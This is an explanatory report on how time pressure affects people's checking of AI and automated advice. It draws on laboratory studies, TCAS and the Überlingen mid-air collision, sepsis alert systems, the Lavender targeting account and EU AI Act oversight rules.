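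People make more mistakes when they try to answer faster, and they can often make fewer by slowing down. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* gives the example of two people judging whether strings of letters are real words. Justin, aged 22, is much quicker, but Mick, aged 73, is right slightly more often. Neither their speed nor their accuracy alone shows who is better at the task. Similarly, it's hard to judge how well someone checks an AI without knowing both how accurate they were and how long they took.

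People in a hurry also take in less. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research in which stress from time pressure narrowed people's attention and reduced their working memory, the amount of information they can hold in mind at once.

*Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* studied people who went through clues in order of importance and decided on the first one that separated the options. Even with this simple rule, they used fewer clues when they had to hurry. Suppose the emergency doctor runs out of time after checking two of the four findings in the linear model, the fever (+1.2) and the shadow (+0.9). Those two give a margin of 2.1, or an 89% probability of pneumonia. The swollen legs and the heart-strain marker would have lowered it to 69%. The doctor would diagnose pneumonia either way, but has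 much less reason to order a test for heart failure at 89%.

Hurrying also strengthens anchoring, which is the influence of the first answer people see. People start from that answer and adjust away from it, which takes effort, and with less time they stop adjusting sooner. If the screen shows "pneumonia" before the doctor has examined the woman, the doctor starts from the AI's answer.

### How long does an explanation take to use?

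In the radiology trial, GPT-4's standard answers averaged 63 words and its step-by-step reasoning averaged 189. At 240 words a minute, a doctor would take about 16 seconds to read the standard answer and 47 to read the reasoning. A doctor with one minute would then have 44 or 13 seconds left to look at the patient and compare the text with the patient's records.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which features of an explanation slow people down. They wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed attentive.

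| Change to the explanation | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |
| Defining concepts on lines of their own, instead of spelling them out where needed | 8 to 13 seconds |

The ranges cover the food and medicine versions of the task. A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. Repeating the same terms more often had no reliable effect.

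The last row surprised the researchers, who had expected separate definitions to save time. They suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. If so, a doctor could take longer to use software that shows "congestion index high" and defines the index elsewhere than software that lists the swollen legs and the marker. Familiar medical terms would probably take less time to use than the aliens' concepts, which were new to everyone.

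How long people took also depended on what they had to do with the explanation. Checking a suggested answer generally took about 4 to 16 seconds longer than working one out from the rules, probably because the suggestions named particular foods or drugs, which people first had to look up. The rules also offered no shortcut like the line through a maze, so people had to work through them anyway to check an answer. People were least accurate when they had to say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict. A doctor faces that kind of question when asking whether the model would still predict pneumonia without the fever.

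In a study by Lage and colleagues, more complicated explanations had no clear effect on people's accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants could take longer over harder explanations. A doctor with a fixed minute can't do that, so the extra difficulty would have to lead to mistakes or skipped checks.

### When is a check worth the delay?

A check is worth its time when the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than the harm done by the delay. As before, let e be the AI's error rate, h the share of its errors the doctor catches, and f the share of its correct answers the doctor wrongly overrides. Let H be the harm from a wrong decision, c the harm to one patient from a minute's wait, t the length of the check in minutes, and n the number of patients it delays, including the one in front of the doctor. The check is worthwhile if

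[eh − (1 − e)f] × H > n × c × t.

If the AI errs in 10% of cases, and the doctor catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers, the bracket is 0.06 − 0.045 = 0.015. In 1,000 checks, the doctor would on average correct 60 wrong answers and override 45 correct ones, preventing 15 wrong decisions on balance. If a wrong decision does as much harm as making one patient wait 200 minutes, an average check is worth 0.015 × 200, or 3 minutes of one patient's waiting.

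Checking by reading the 63-word answer takes 16 seconds and is worthwhile if it delays no more than 11 patients, including the woman. Reading the 189-word answer takes 47 seconds, and if it catches no more errors than the short one, the limit falls to three patients. A doctor could reasonably read the long version when the waiting room is empty and the patient is stable, but skip it on a busy night.

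Individual cases can differ greatly from the average. If the AI is unsure about this woman and errs in 30% of cases like hers, the bracket rises to 0.145 and the check is worth 29 minutes of waiting, nearly ten times as much. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tests a policy of giving people more time when the AI is less confident. Its hypothesis was that extra time helps people move away from a wrong AI answer if they know something the AI doesn't. Swaroop and colleagues report that more time reduced anchoring in that work and let people follow their own knowledge more. If someone knows nothing that the AI doesn't, h is no higher than f, and more time won't make the check worthwhile with an AI that is usually right.

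The formula treats h and f as fixed, but both may get worse when the doctor hurries.

### Treating aliens against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues adapted the alien puzzles to measure this. Participants played doctors and used each alien's symptoms and a set of rules to choose a medicine. Some puzzles had a best medicine, worth 1 point, and a second-best one, worth half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to its recommendation.

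Two on-screen clocks created the time pressure. One counted down the whole session. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero. People could still answer after it turned red.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with the clocks on in every other block. When the AI's advice came first, people repeated its wrong or second-best answers 51% of the time without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with the clocks on kept up their faster pace after the clocks disappeared, which would have hidden some of the clocks' effect. If the same happens in hospitals, a doctor may go on checking too little after a rush ends.

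The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with or without the clocks. In this table, overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best answers that people repeated.

| Help from the AI | Clocks | Accuracy | Seconds per case | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Advice first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 |
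| Advice first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| Own answer first, then advice | No | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 |
| Own answer first, then advice | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |

With advice first, time per case fell by almost half and overreliance rose from 0.41 to 0.59, but accuracy fell by only three points. A fourth group, which got a random mix of the three arrangements, had an accuracy of 0.73 both with and without the clocks.

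Participants could quickly confirm that the alien had the symptom named in the AI's explanation and that the medicine treated it. This showed that the medicine was acceptable, but to know whether it was the best, they had to compare it with the other options, as with the three-exit maze.

### How can accuracy hold up when checking declines?

In 100 puzzles, the AI gave about 40 answers that were wrong or second-best. People who saw the AI's advice first repeated about 16 of these without a time limit and 24 with one. Accepting seven or eight more imperfect answers lowers the score by less than seven or eight points, because some of those answers earned half a point and people would not always have found a better one themselves. Without AI, people working under the time limit scored only 0.51.

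Time limits lowered the accuracy of people working alone by 15 points but had no effect on the AI. Its 60 best answers were equally good whether or not anyone checked them. A person who relies more on the AI therefore gets a larger share of their score from answers that time pressure doesn't affect.

It is therefore more informative to look at what the person adds. Accepting every answer would have scored about 0.70. With advice first, people beat that by seven points without the clocks and by four with them, so their own contribution fell by almost half. (The three-point drop in accuracy is small enough that chance could explain much of it. The rise in overreliance is better established.)

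Whether this is a bad trade depends on the patients still waiting. At 76 seconds a case, a person can treat about 16 aliens in a 20-minute session and earn about 12 points. At 41 seconds, they can treat 29 and earn about 22, but the points lost to poor choices also roughly double, from under four to nearly eight. The faster pace is better if untreated patients come to more harm than wrongly treated ones. It may well not be better in an emergency department, where a wrong treatment can do more damage than a short wait.

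### People who habitually overrely

People who overrelied on the AI more than average in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too, and they answered faster. Personality questionnaires predicted overreliance only weakly.

Swaroop and colleagues then looked at how these people did under time pressure in the group that got a mix of arrangements. On hard puzzles, their accuracy was 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to give their own answer before seeing it. Answering first took them longer. People who overrelied less were about equally accurate either way, and on hard puzzles they were quicker with advice first.

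This suggests slowing down only the people and cases that need it, but the comparison was exploratory and probably involved only about two dozen habitual overreliers. The 55% is also odd, because the AI was as accurate on hard puzzles as on easy ones, so accepting every answer would have scored about 70%. People who followed too many bad recommendations must also have rejected or misread many good ones. Their main problem was choosing which answers to accept, and making them think first raised their accuracy only to the AI's level.

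### Pathologists with ten seconds

Experts also rely on AI more when they are hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate, example images and markings of the cells the AI had detected. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

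The researchers measured how far each final estimate had moved towards the AI's:

weight on advice = |final − own| / (|final − AI's| + |final − own|).

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 30% gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but not large difference. In this example, it would move the final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%. Each step up in professional experience (from under 5 years to 5–10, for instance) was associated with a weight about 0.06 lower, a difference as large as the countdown's.

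A small shift can still change a patient's treatment if it crosses a threshold. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells to work reliably, so Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert's estimate was on the correct side of 25% without the AI but moved to the wrong side with it. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. These wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 19 cases and the size of the errors varied widely within both.

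The AI still helped the experts overall. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. As in the alien puzzles, the AI made up for most of the accuracy they lost by hurrying. At the 25% threshold, though, the experts switched from their own earlier judgement to the AI's 67 times, and their earlier judgement had been right in 38 of those cases.

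*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a nearly identical rise in the weight on AI advice under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55. It has the same number of participants and assessments, so it probably draws on the same experiment and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. It also reports that the experts' confidence in their answers hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it.

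### When hurried people follow the AI less

Other experiments have found the opposite. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the time they had to study the problem depended on the task.

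Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is critical. Participants searched X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Having less time hurt the performance of people working without the automation. It also hurt those working with it if the automation's advice came before their own inspection, but not if it came afterwards. In most cases, people and the automation together did worse than the automation alone.

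Anchoring could explain much of this disagreement, since hurrying would keep people close to the answer they started with. The people in Cao's experiment already had their own answer when the AI's suggestion appeared. They generally stuck to it, and with little time left, they had less chance to move away from it. The pathologists had given their own estimates two weeks earlier, so in the second round they saw the AI's number from the start. The alien puzzles fit this pattern too, since time pressure raised overreliance by 18 points when the advice came first and by 8 when it came second.

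The effect of time pressure also depends on how good the automation is and how much people would otherwise use it. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice more and matched or beat its performance. But time pressure brought no benefit in the luggage experiments, which also included a highly reliable aid, so high reliability alone doesn't ensure that time pressure will help.

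Neither explanation accounts for every case. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), participants also answered before seeing the AI's advice, and one admitted to just going along with the AI in the timed cases.

### A deadline or a fine

Haduong and Smith compared a time limit with the threat of losing money. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. An AI gave them advice that was right for half of the reviews. Everyone could earn 50 cents for each correct answer. In one condition, participants also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. In another, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

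With a 30-second limit, people took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, and their accuracy fell. The researchers attribute the drop to rushing, since people had ten seconds to spare on average. But the reviews were 45 to 120 words long, and at 240 words a minute the longest would take the full 30 seconds to read, so some people may have had to skim.

The threat of a fine made people spend 40% longer on their own answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The extra care did little good because these reviews contained few clues that anyone could use.

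Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a paragraph by ChatGPT. Without added pressure, people given ChatGPT's paragraphs were better at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, but this advantage disappeared under pressure. People could not use the paragraphs to verify the advice, because ChatGPT could write one supporting either verdict on the same review.

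Greinecker (2025), in *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, found similar effects when 239 people had to say whether the cartoon character Waldo was hidden in a crowded picture. A time limit made them less accurate and more likely to follow the AI. Highlighting parts of the picture made them faster and more likely to follow the AI, but no more accurate. The increase in agreement included cases where the AI wrongly said Waldo was absent. Greinecker compares this to a doctor wrongly accepting that a patient has no tumour.

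### When the case itself takes up the attention

A difficult case can also leave a doctor short of attention. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, recorded the brain activity of 34 people as they identified objects in blurred and distorted pictures. They had six seconds to choose among four options, then saw the AI's answer and chose again. For half the pictures, they also saw a heat map. The AI was right 80% of the time.

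The researchers used the recordings to sort each person's decisions into low and high mental workload. When workload was low, people and the AI together did better than either alone. When workload was high, the odds that people would resist wrong advice were about a tenth as large. Someone who resisted nine out of ten wrong answers at low workload, for example, would resist fewer than half at high workload. People switched to the AI's answer more readily under high workload but were worse at judging when they should. They were no better at accepting right advice, so they hadn't simply decided to trust the AI on hard pictures.

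Heat maps made no significant difference at either level. Zhang and colleagues note that the highlighted area often looks sensible even when the AI is wrong.

The high-workload pictures were mostly the ones that were harder to make out, so people also had less knowledge of their own to check the AI's answer against. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a doctor's workload came from something else, such as a ringing phone or a second patient. Under a time limit, an unclear scan would cause both problems, because it takes longer to read and gives the doctor less to check the AI against.

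### How long people look when nobody is rushing them

Even without a deadline, people may barely look at an explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted which university students would drop out. Each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Most also saw which facts about the student had mattered most to the AI's prediction, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

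People took a median of 5.9 seconds to make the final decision, long enough to read about 24 words. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it.

These people were not careless. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's answer, and those who decided within two seconds were at least as accurate as those who took longer, though the slower decisions may have taken longer because the cases were harder. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where the AI's answer matched everyone's first answer, so nobody had much reason to read on.

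People spent about four times as long on text explanations as on the AI's answer alone, and about three times as long on bar charts. Both made people more likely to change their minds. Despite the extra time, participants with no experience of AI could hardly tell good advice from bad. Text led 77% of them to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, and 73% when it was wrong and they were right.

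People spent only about half as long on the final decision when the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save time, since matching answers are more likely to be right than conflicting ones. But it leaves the least time for cases where the person and the AI have made the same mistake. If the emergency doctor already suspects pneumonia and the AI predicts it too, the doctor will probably barely glance at the explanation, even if it mentions the swollen legs.

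## How do cockpits, hospitals and other urgent settings use machine advice?

Most people in the deadline experiments risked only points or a small payment. Pilots, hospital staff and military officers also act on machine advice in a hurry, and their mistakes can kill people. Airline pilots have the least time. Their collision-avoidance system gives them an instruction without a reason, and they are usually right to follow it.

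### Climb or descend

Large airliners carry TCAS (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), a last defence if air traffic controllers fail to keep two aircraft apart. Its traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") warns the pilots to look for another aircraft and get ready. Its resolution advisory gives an instruction, such as "Climb, climb", and the cockpit display shows how fast to climb or descend. A resolution advisory typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation.

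A booklet from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, explains how TCAS works. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply, usually with their altitude. From several replies it calculates how long the two aircraft have before they are closest:

time in seconds = distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots × 3,600.

Two aircraft 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots are 35 seconds from their closest approach. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, 35 seconds is the threshold for a resolution advisory, provided the aircraft are also at similar altitudes or soon will be.

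TCAS then projects what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended, assuming that the pilot reacts within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It generally picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can. It then chooses the mildest instruction that gives enough distance. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

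A pilot who reacts as TCAS assumes will climb about 710 feet in 35 seconds. TCAS is designed to provide at least 600 feet of separation at that altitude. Each second of delay reduces the climb by 25 feet, so a pilot who reacts five seconds later than assumed will fall short of that separation if the other aircraft stays level. Spending 16 seconds reading an explanation as long as GPT-4's standard answers to the radiologists would leave the pilot only about 310 feet higher, unless a later instruction to climb faster made up some of the difference.

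Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. EUROCONTROL adds that pilots can't judge at the time whether the advisory is necessary, and shouldn't try. The cockpit's map of nearby traffic can be wrong by up to 30 degrees about another aircraft's direction, and it doesn't show what the other crew intends to do. The FAA's booklet allows an exception if the crew can definitely see the aircraft that caused the advisory and are sure of staying clear of it. EUROCONTROL is stricter, because pilots sometimes identify the wrong aircraft. Both say pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

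### Two instructions at Überlingen

The rule was less clear on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had been flying at about 36,000 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

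| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev is starting to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS says "climb"; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
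| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot repeats that it says to climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, both descending |

Unlike TCAS, the controller gave a reason for his instruction. There was crossing traffic, as he said, and the BFU thinks that mentioning the other aircraft twice made his instruction more convincing. But the traffic was only a reason to change altitude. It didn't favour descending over climbing, just as breathlessness doesn't favour pneumonia over heart failure.

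BFU suggests three explanations for the captain's choice, but says it can't determine which is right. He may have expected controllers to resolve such conflicts, he may have doubted that TCAS could overrule a controller, or he may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. Knowing about the opposite instruction would have given him a strong reason to climb. Nobody had time to explain it during the emergency, but a training course could have covered it, and he had taken a TCAS course 18 months earlier.

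The crew had also already begun to follow the controller's instruction when the TCAS instruction to climb came. This fits the anchoring seen in the laboratory experiments, although one accident can't show that the crew followed the controller because that instruction came first.

The written rules were inconsistent about whether pilots should follow TCAS or air traffic control when the two conflicted. An international procedures document said that nothing in it should stop pilots from using their best judgement. The Tupolev's operations manual described looking out of the window and following controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow it over the controller. The BFU listed these inconsistencies among the causes of the accident, along with the controller's late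 reaction and management's years of tolerating one controller working alone at night.

### A clear rule, and clearer words

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, changed its rules so that a resolution advisory overrides a controller's instruction, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Once a pilot reports following an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path and is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from the other aircraft. The pilot therefore doesn't have to choose between the advisory and the controller during the emergency.

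The accident also exposed a weakness in TCAS. The system could already reverse an instruction, but it worked poorly when two aircraft at similar altitudes were both climbing or both descending because one pilot had disobeyed its instruction. Version 7.1, whose standard came out in June 2008, handles this better.

The new version also replaced an instruction that some pilots had misunderstood. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite. The new instruction is "Level off, level off". This sometimes requires a bigger change than necessary, but the FAA preferred an unambiguous instruction.

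Pilots still don't always comply. Some misread the display, some follow the controller instead, and some try to avoid the other aircraft by eye. EUROCONTROL warns that a wrong response can be more dangerous than having no TCAS, because the other aircraft's unit bases its manoeuvre on the expected response.

### How good is the advice?

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, to about one in every 650 million flight hours, although traffic has grown eightfold. It describes TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, as an important contributor. But radar, air traffic control and training also improved over that period, and airlines adopted TCAS widely only in the 1990s, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of TCAS alone.

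Simulations give a better estimate of TCAS's effect. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, simulated millions of encounters based on American radar records. They counted a near-collision whenever two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. For every 1,000 near-collisions without TCAS, about 36 happened with it, including about 16 that TCAS caused. The simulations used a standard model of how pilots respond, so they don't cover crews that do the opposite of what TCAS advises.

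A pilot who follows every advisory will therefore very occasionally fly into danger because of one. The rule is still a good one, because pilots have little chance of identifying those cases and so are unlikely to improve on the advisories by overriding them. At Überlingen, the aircraft were approaching each other at about 710 knots in the dark, and the BFU concluded that neither crew could have recognised by eye how close they were until a few seconds before the collision.

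Most advisories are also unnecessary in hindsight. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of recorded American alerts came during normal operations, over half of them when pilots were deliberately passing 500 feet above or below one another by sight. If p is the chance that following an advisory prevents a collision, H the harm of a collision and c the cost of an unnecessary manoeuvre, following it is worthwhile when

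p × H > c.

When a pilot follows an unnecessary collision-avoidance advisory, the plane usually moves only a few hundred feet up or down, and the controller has some extra work. Even if only one advisory in 10,000 prevented a collision, pilots should follow them all as long as a collision is more than 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb. A doctor can't apply the same reasoning so easily to a diagnosis, because treating the wrong disease can do serious harm.

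Unnecessary alerts can also distract pilots and make them trust the system less. This was one of the main reasons for designing a successor.

### A successor with no rules to read

TCAS relies on many if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand. An engineer can read any one of them, but changing one can affect collisions and alerts in ways that are hard to predict. According to Holland and colleagues, the few changes in version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and test.

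The newer system, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its engineers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, including how uncertain that behaviour is. They also assign costs to near-collisions, alerts, changes of instruction and other events. A computer then calculates the expected cost of every possible action in every situation. In simplified form, the cost of taking action a in situation s is

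Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′).

C is the immediate cost, and P is the probability that the action leads to situation s′ a moment later. The last term is the cost of the best action a′ in that situation. The equation therefore takes into account that the system can change its instruction later.

The computer does this work before the table goes into an aircraft. In flight, the system estimates the current situation once a second and looks up the action with the lowest penalty. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation, not alerting the pilot has a penalty of 0.8 and levelling off has a penalty of 0.1, so the pilot gets an instruction to level off.

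If the pilot asked why, "0.1 is less than 0.8" would be a faithful but unhelpful answer. The pilot hasn't lost anything, because TCAS doesn't give reasons either, and the version of ACAS X for airliners uses the same set of instructions. The engineers can no longer point to the rule behind a particular alert, but they can see what the system aims for and change its behaviour by changing the costs.

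Holland and colleagues developed nine versions of ACAS X in 15 months. The first three gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive ones that make pilots climb or descend. The researchers raised the general penalty for alerting and added another that grew with the difference between the instruction and what the aircraft was already doing. The ninth version gave about half as many alerts as TCAS and 28% fewer disruptive ones. For every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen without any system, about 15 happened with ACAS X and 36 with TCAS.

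The engineers also looked for instructions that pilots would find hard to accept. For example, pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them, even when passing through its altitude early is the safest choice. So the engineers tried to limit both these instructions and sudden reversals. Since pilots can't ask for a reason, the engineers had to consider in advance which instructions might make pilots hesitate.

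A European Commission regulation (2025) lets larger airliners carry either TCAS version 7.1 or the new system. FlightGlobal reported that the regulation would take effect on 10 March 2025. A commentary on the International Federation of Airworthiness website says that commercial aircraft already carry such a system and calls it "AI-augmented". If the system is AI, it is an unusual kind, because the table stays fixed during the flight and engineers can test it before installing it.

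### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospital staff usually have minutes to hours to respond to a sepsis alert, much longer than a pilot has, but the alert is also much harder to get right. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. About 7% of the patients developed sepsis.

| Result at an alert threshold of 6 | Share |
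|---|---|
| Hospital stays with an alert | 18% |
| Sepsis cases the model flagged | 33% |
| Alerted stays in which the patient had sepsis | 12% |

Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the model would have raised no alert for two-thirds of sepsis cases. An alert could have helped most when staff had not given antibiotics in time, but the model flagged only 183 such patients, or 7% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. The later study of four health systems supports this, since the systems needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases.

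The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, had better results. It asks a clinician to assess each alert and confirm or dismiss it. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on sepsis patients at five hospitals that used it. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

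This was not a randomised trial, so the alert may not explain all of the difference in survival. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients whose sepsis was more obvious or whose ward was less busy, and either could also affect survival. The researchers adjusted for many differences but couldn't measure everything a clinician notices at the bedside.

Katharine Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians who used TREWS and found that they could come to trust it without a deep understanding of machine learning. Experience with the system, endorsement by experts and a design that left decisions to the clinician all mattered. Pilots also rely on training and their systems' track record instead of an explanation of each alert, but they have much less freedom to disagree with an alert.

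Clinicians can follow some of an AI's treatment advice without accepting all of it. In 2023, Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues showed 24 intensive-care clinicians real sepsis cases with an AI's recommendations for fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Explanations generally increased their confidence in the AI. Some clinicians ignored the recommendations and some trusted them, but often they followed one part and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. For instance, a doctor might start the drug but give less fluid than the AI recommended and check the patient again in an hour.

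Negotiating with a machine's recommendation makes sense when a doctor can give part of a treatment and watch what happens. Because doctors may follow a recommendation only in part, a single count of accepted recommendations can miss much of what they do. By contrast, a pilot who compromised between "climb" and "descend" by staying level would lose much of the separation that the collision-avoidance system TCAS was meant to provide.

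### Reviewing military targets

Military officers may also have little time to review a machine's recommendation. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. According to the magazine, reviewers often checked only that the target was a man, and did not have to examine why the system had selected him or the intelligence behind the selection.

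The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Checking a target's sex would catch an error only if the system had selected a woman. It would not reveal that the system had wrongly linked a man to an armed group, so a reviewer could do this check every time and still miss most of the errors.

The Israeli military disputed the account. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must independently confirm that each target meets the requirements of international law. Outsiders can't check the error rate or how long reviews usually took, so this evidence is much weaker than the recordings from Überlingen.

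The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set a minimum review time or specify what reasons they must see.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 requires civilian systems classed as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without enough checking. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

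The Act doesn't specify how much time an overseer needs. A hospital could let a doctor override any prediction but still leave too little time to find out which ones are wrong.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation comes afterwards and is for the patient, so it wouldn't help the emergency doctor decide. The right also covers only uses listed in the Act, which include software that ranks emergency patients by urgency but not every medical device. The woman might therefore have a right to an explanation of her place in the queue but not of the model's prediction of pneumonia.

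The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The later date would probably apply to the doctor's diagnostic model.

### When can people act without a reason?

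| | Collision avoidance | Sepsis alerts | Lavender, as officers described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Seconds | Minutes to hours | About 20 seconds in one account |
| Output | Climb, descend or a similar instruction | A warning or risk score | A suspected militant |
| Reason for the person acting | None | Varies by system | Reviewers did not have to examine it |
| Who may override | The pilot, if following it would endanger the aircraft | The clinician | The reviewing officer |
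| Record | Large benefit in simulations, supported by long use | Mixed | Disputed, with no public test |

Collision avoidance is a narrow task. The system needs the positions and motion of two aircraft, and it mainly advises pilots to climb or descend. The physics is the same everywhere, but a sepsis model's performance depends on how each hospital tests and treats its patients, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

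Pilots can also learn the main limits of TCAS in advance. It can't detect aircraft without a working transponder, and it gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. Katz and colleagues add that TCAS doesn't issue an advisory when the other aircraft's path is too uncertain. The emergency doctor has no such list of limits for a model that may have learned to recognise a portable X-ray machine.

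In 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew a TCAS prototype for about 900 hours with its displays hidden from the pilots, while observers recorded the alerts. In a second trial in 1987, which lasted about 1,200 hours, pilots could see and follow the advice. Two more airlines then flew over 4,500 hours with near-final equipment. Regulators kept collecting reports after TCAS entered general use, and learned from them that pilots were misreading "Adjust vertical speed".

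This testing was not enough to prevent the collision at Überlingen. Both aircraft had approved equipment, and they would have missed each other if both crews had followed its instructions. The Tupolev's crew lacked a clear rule, fixed beforehand, about which instruction to follow.

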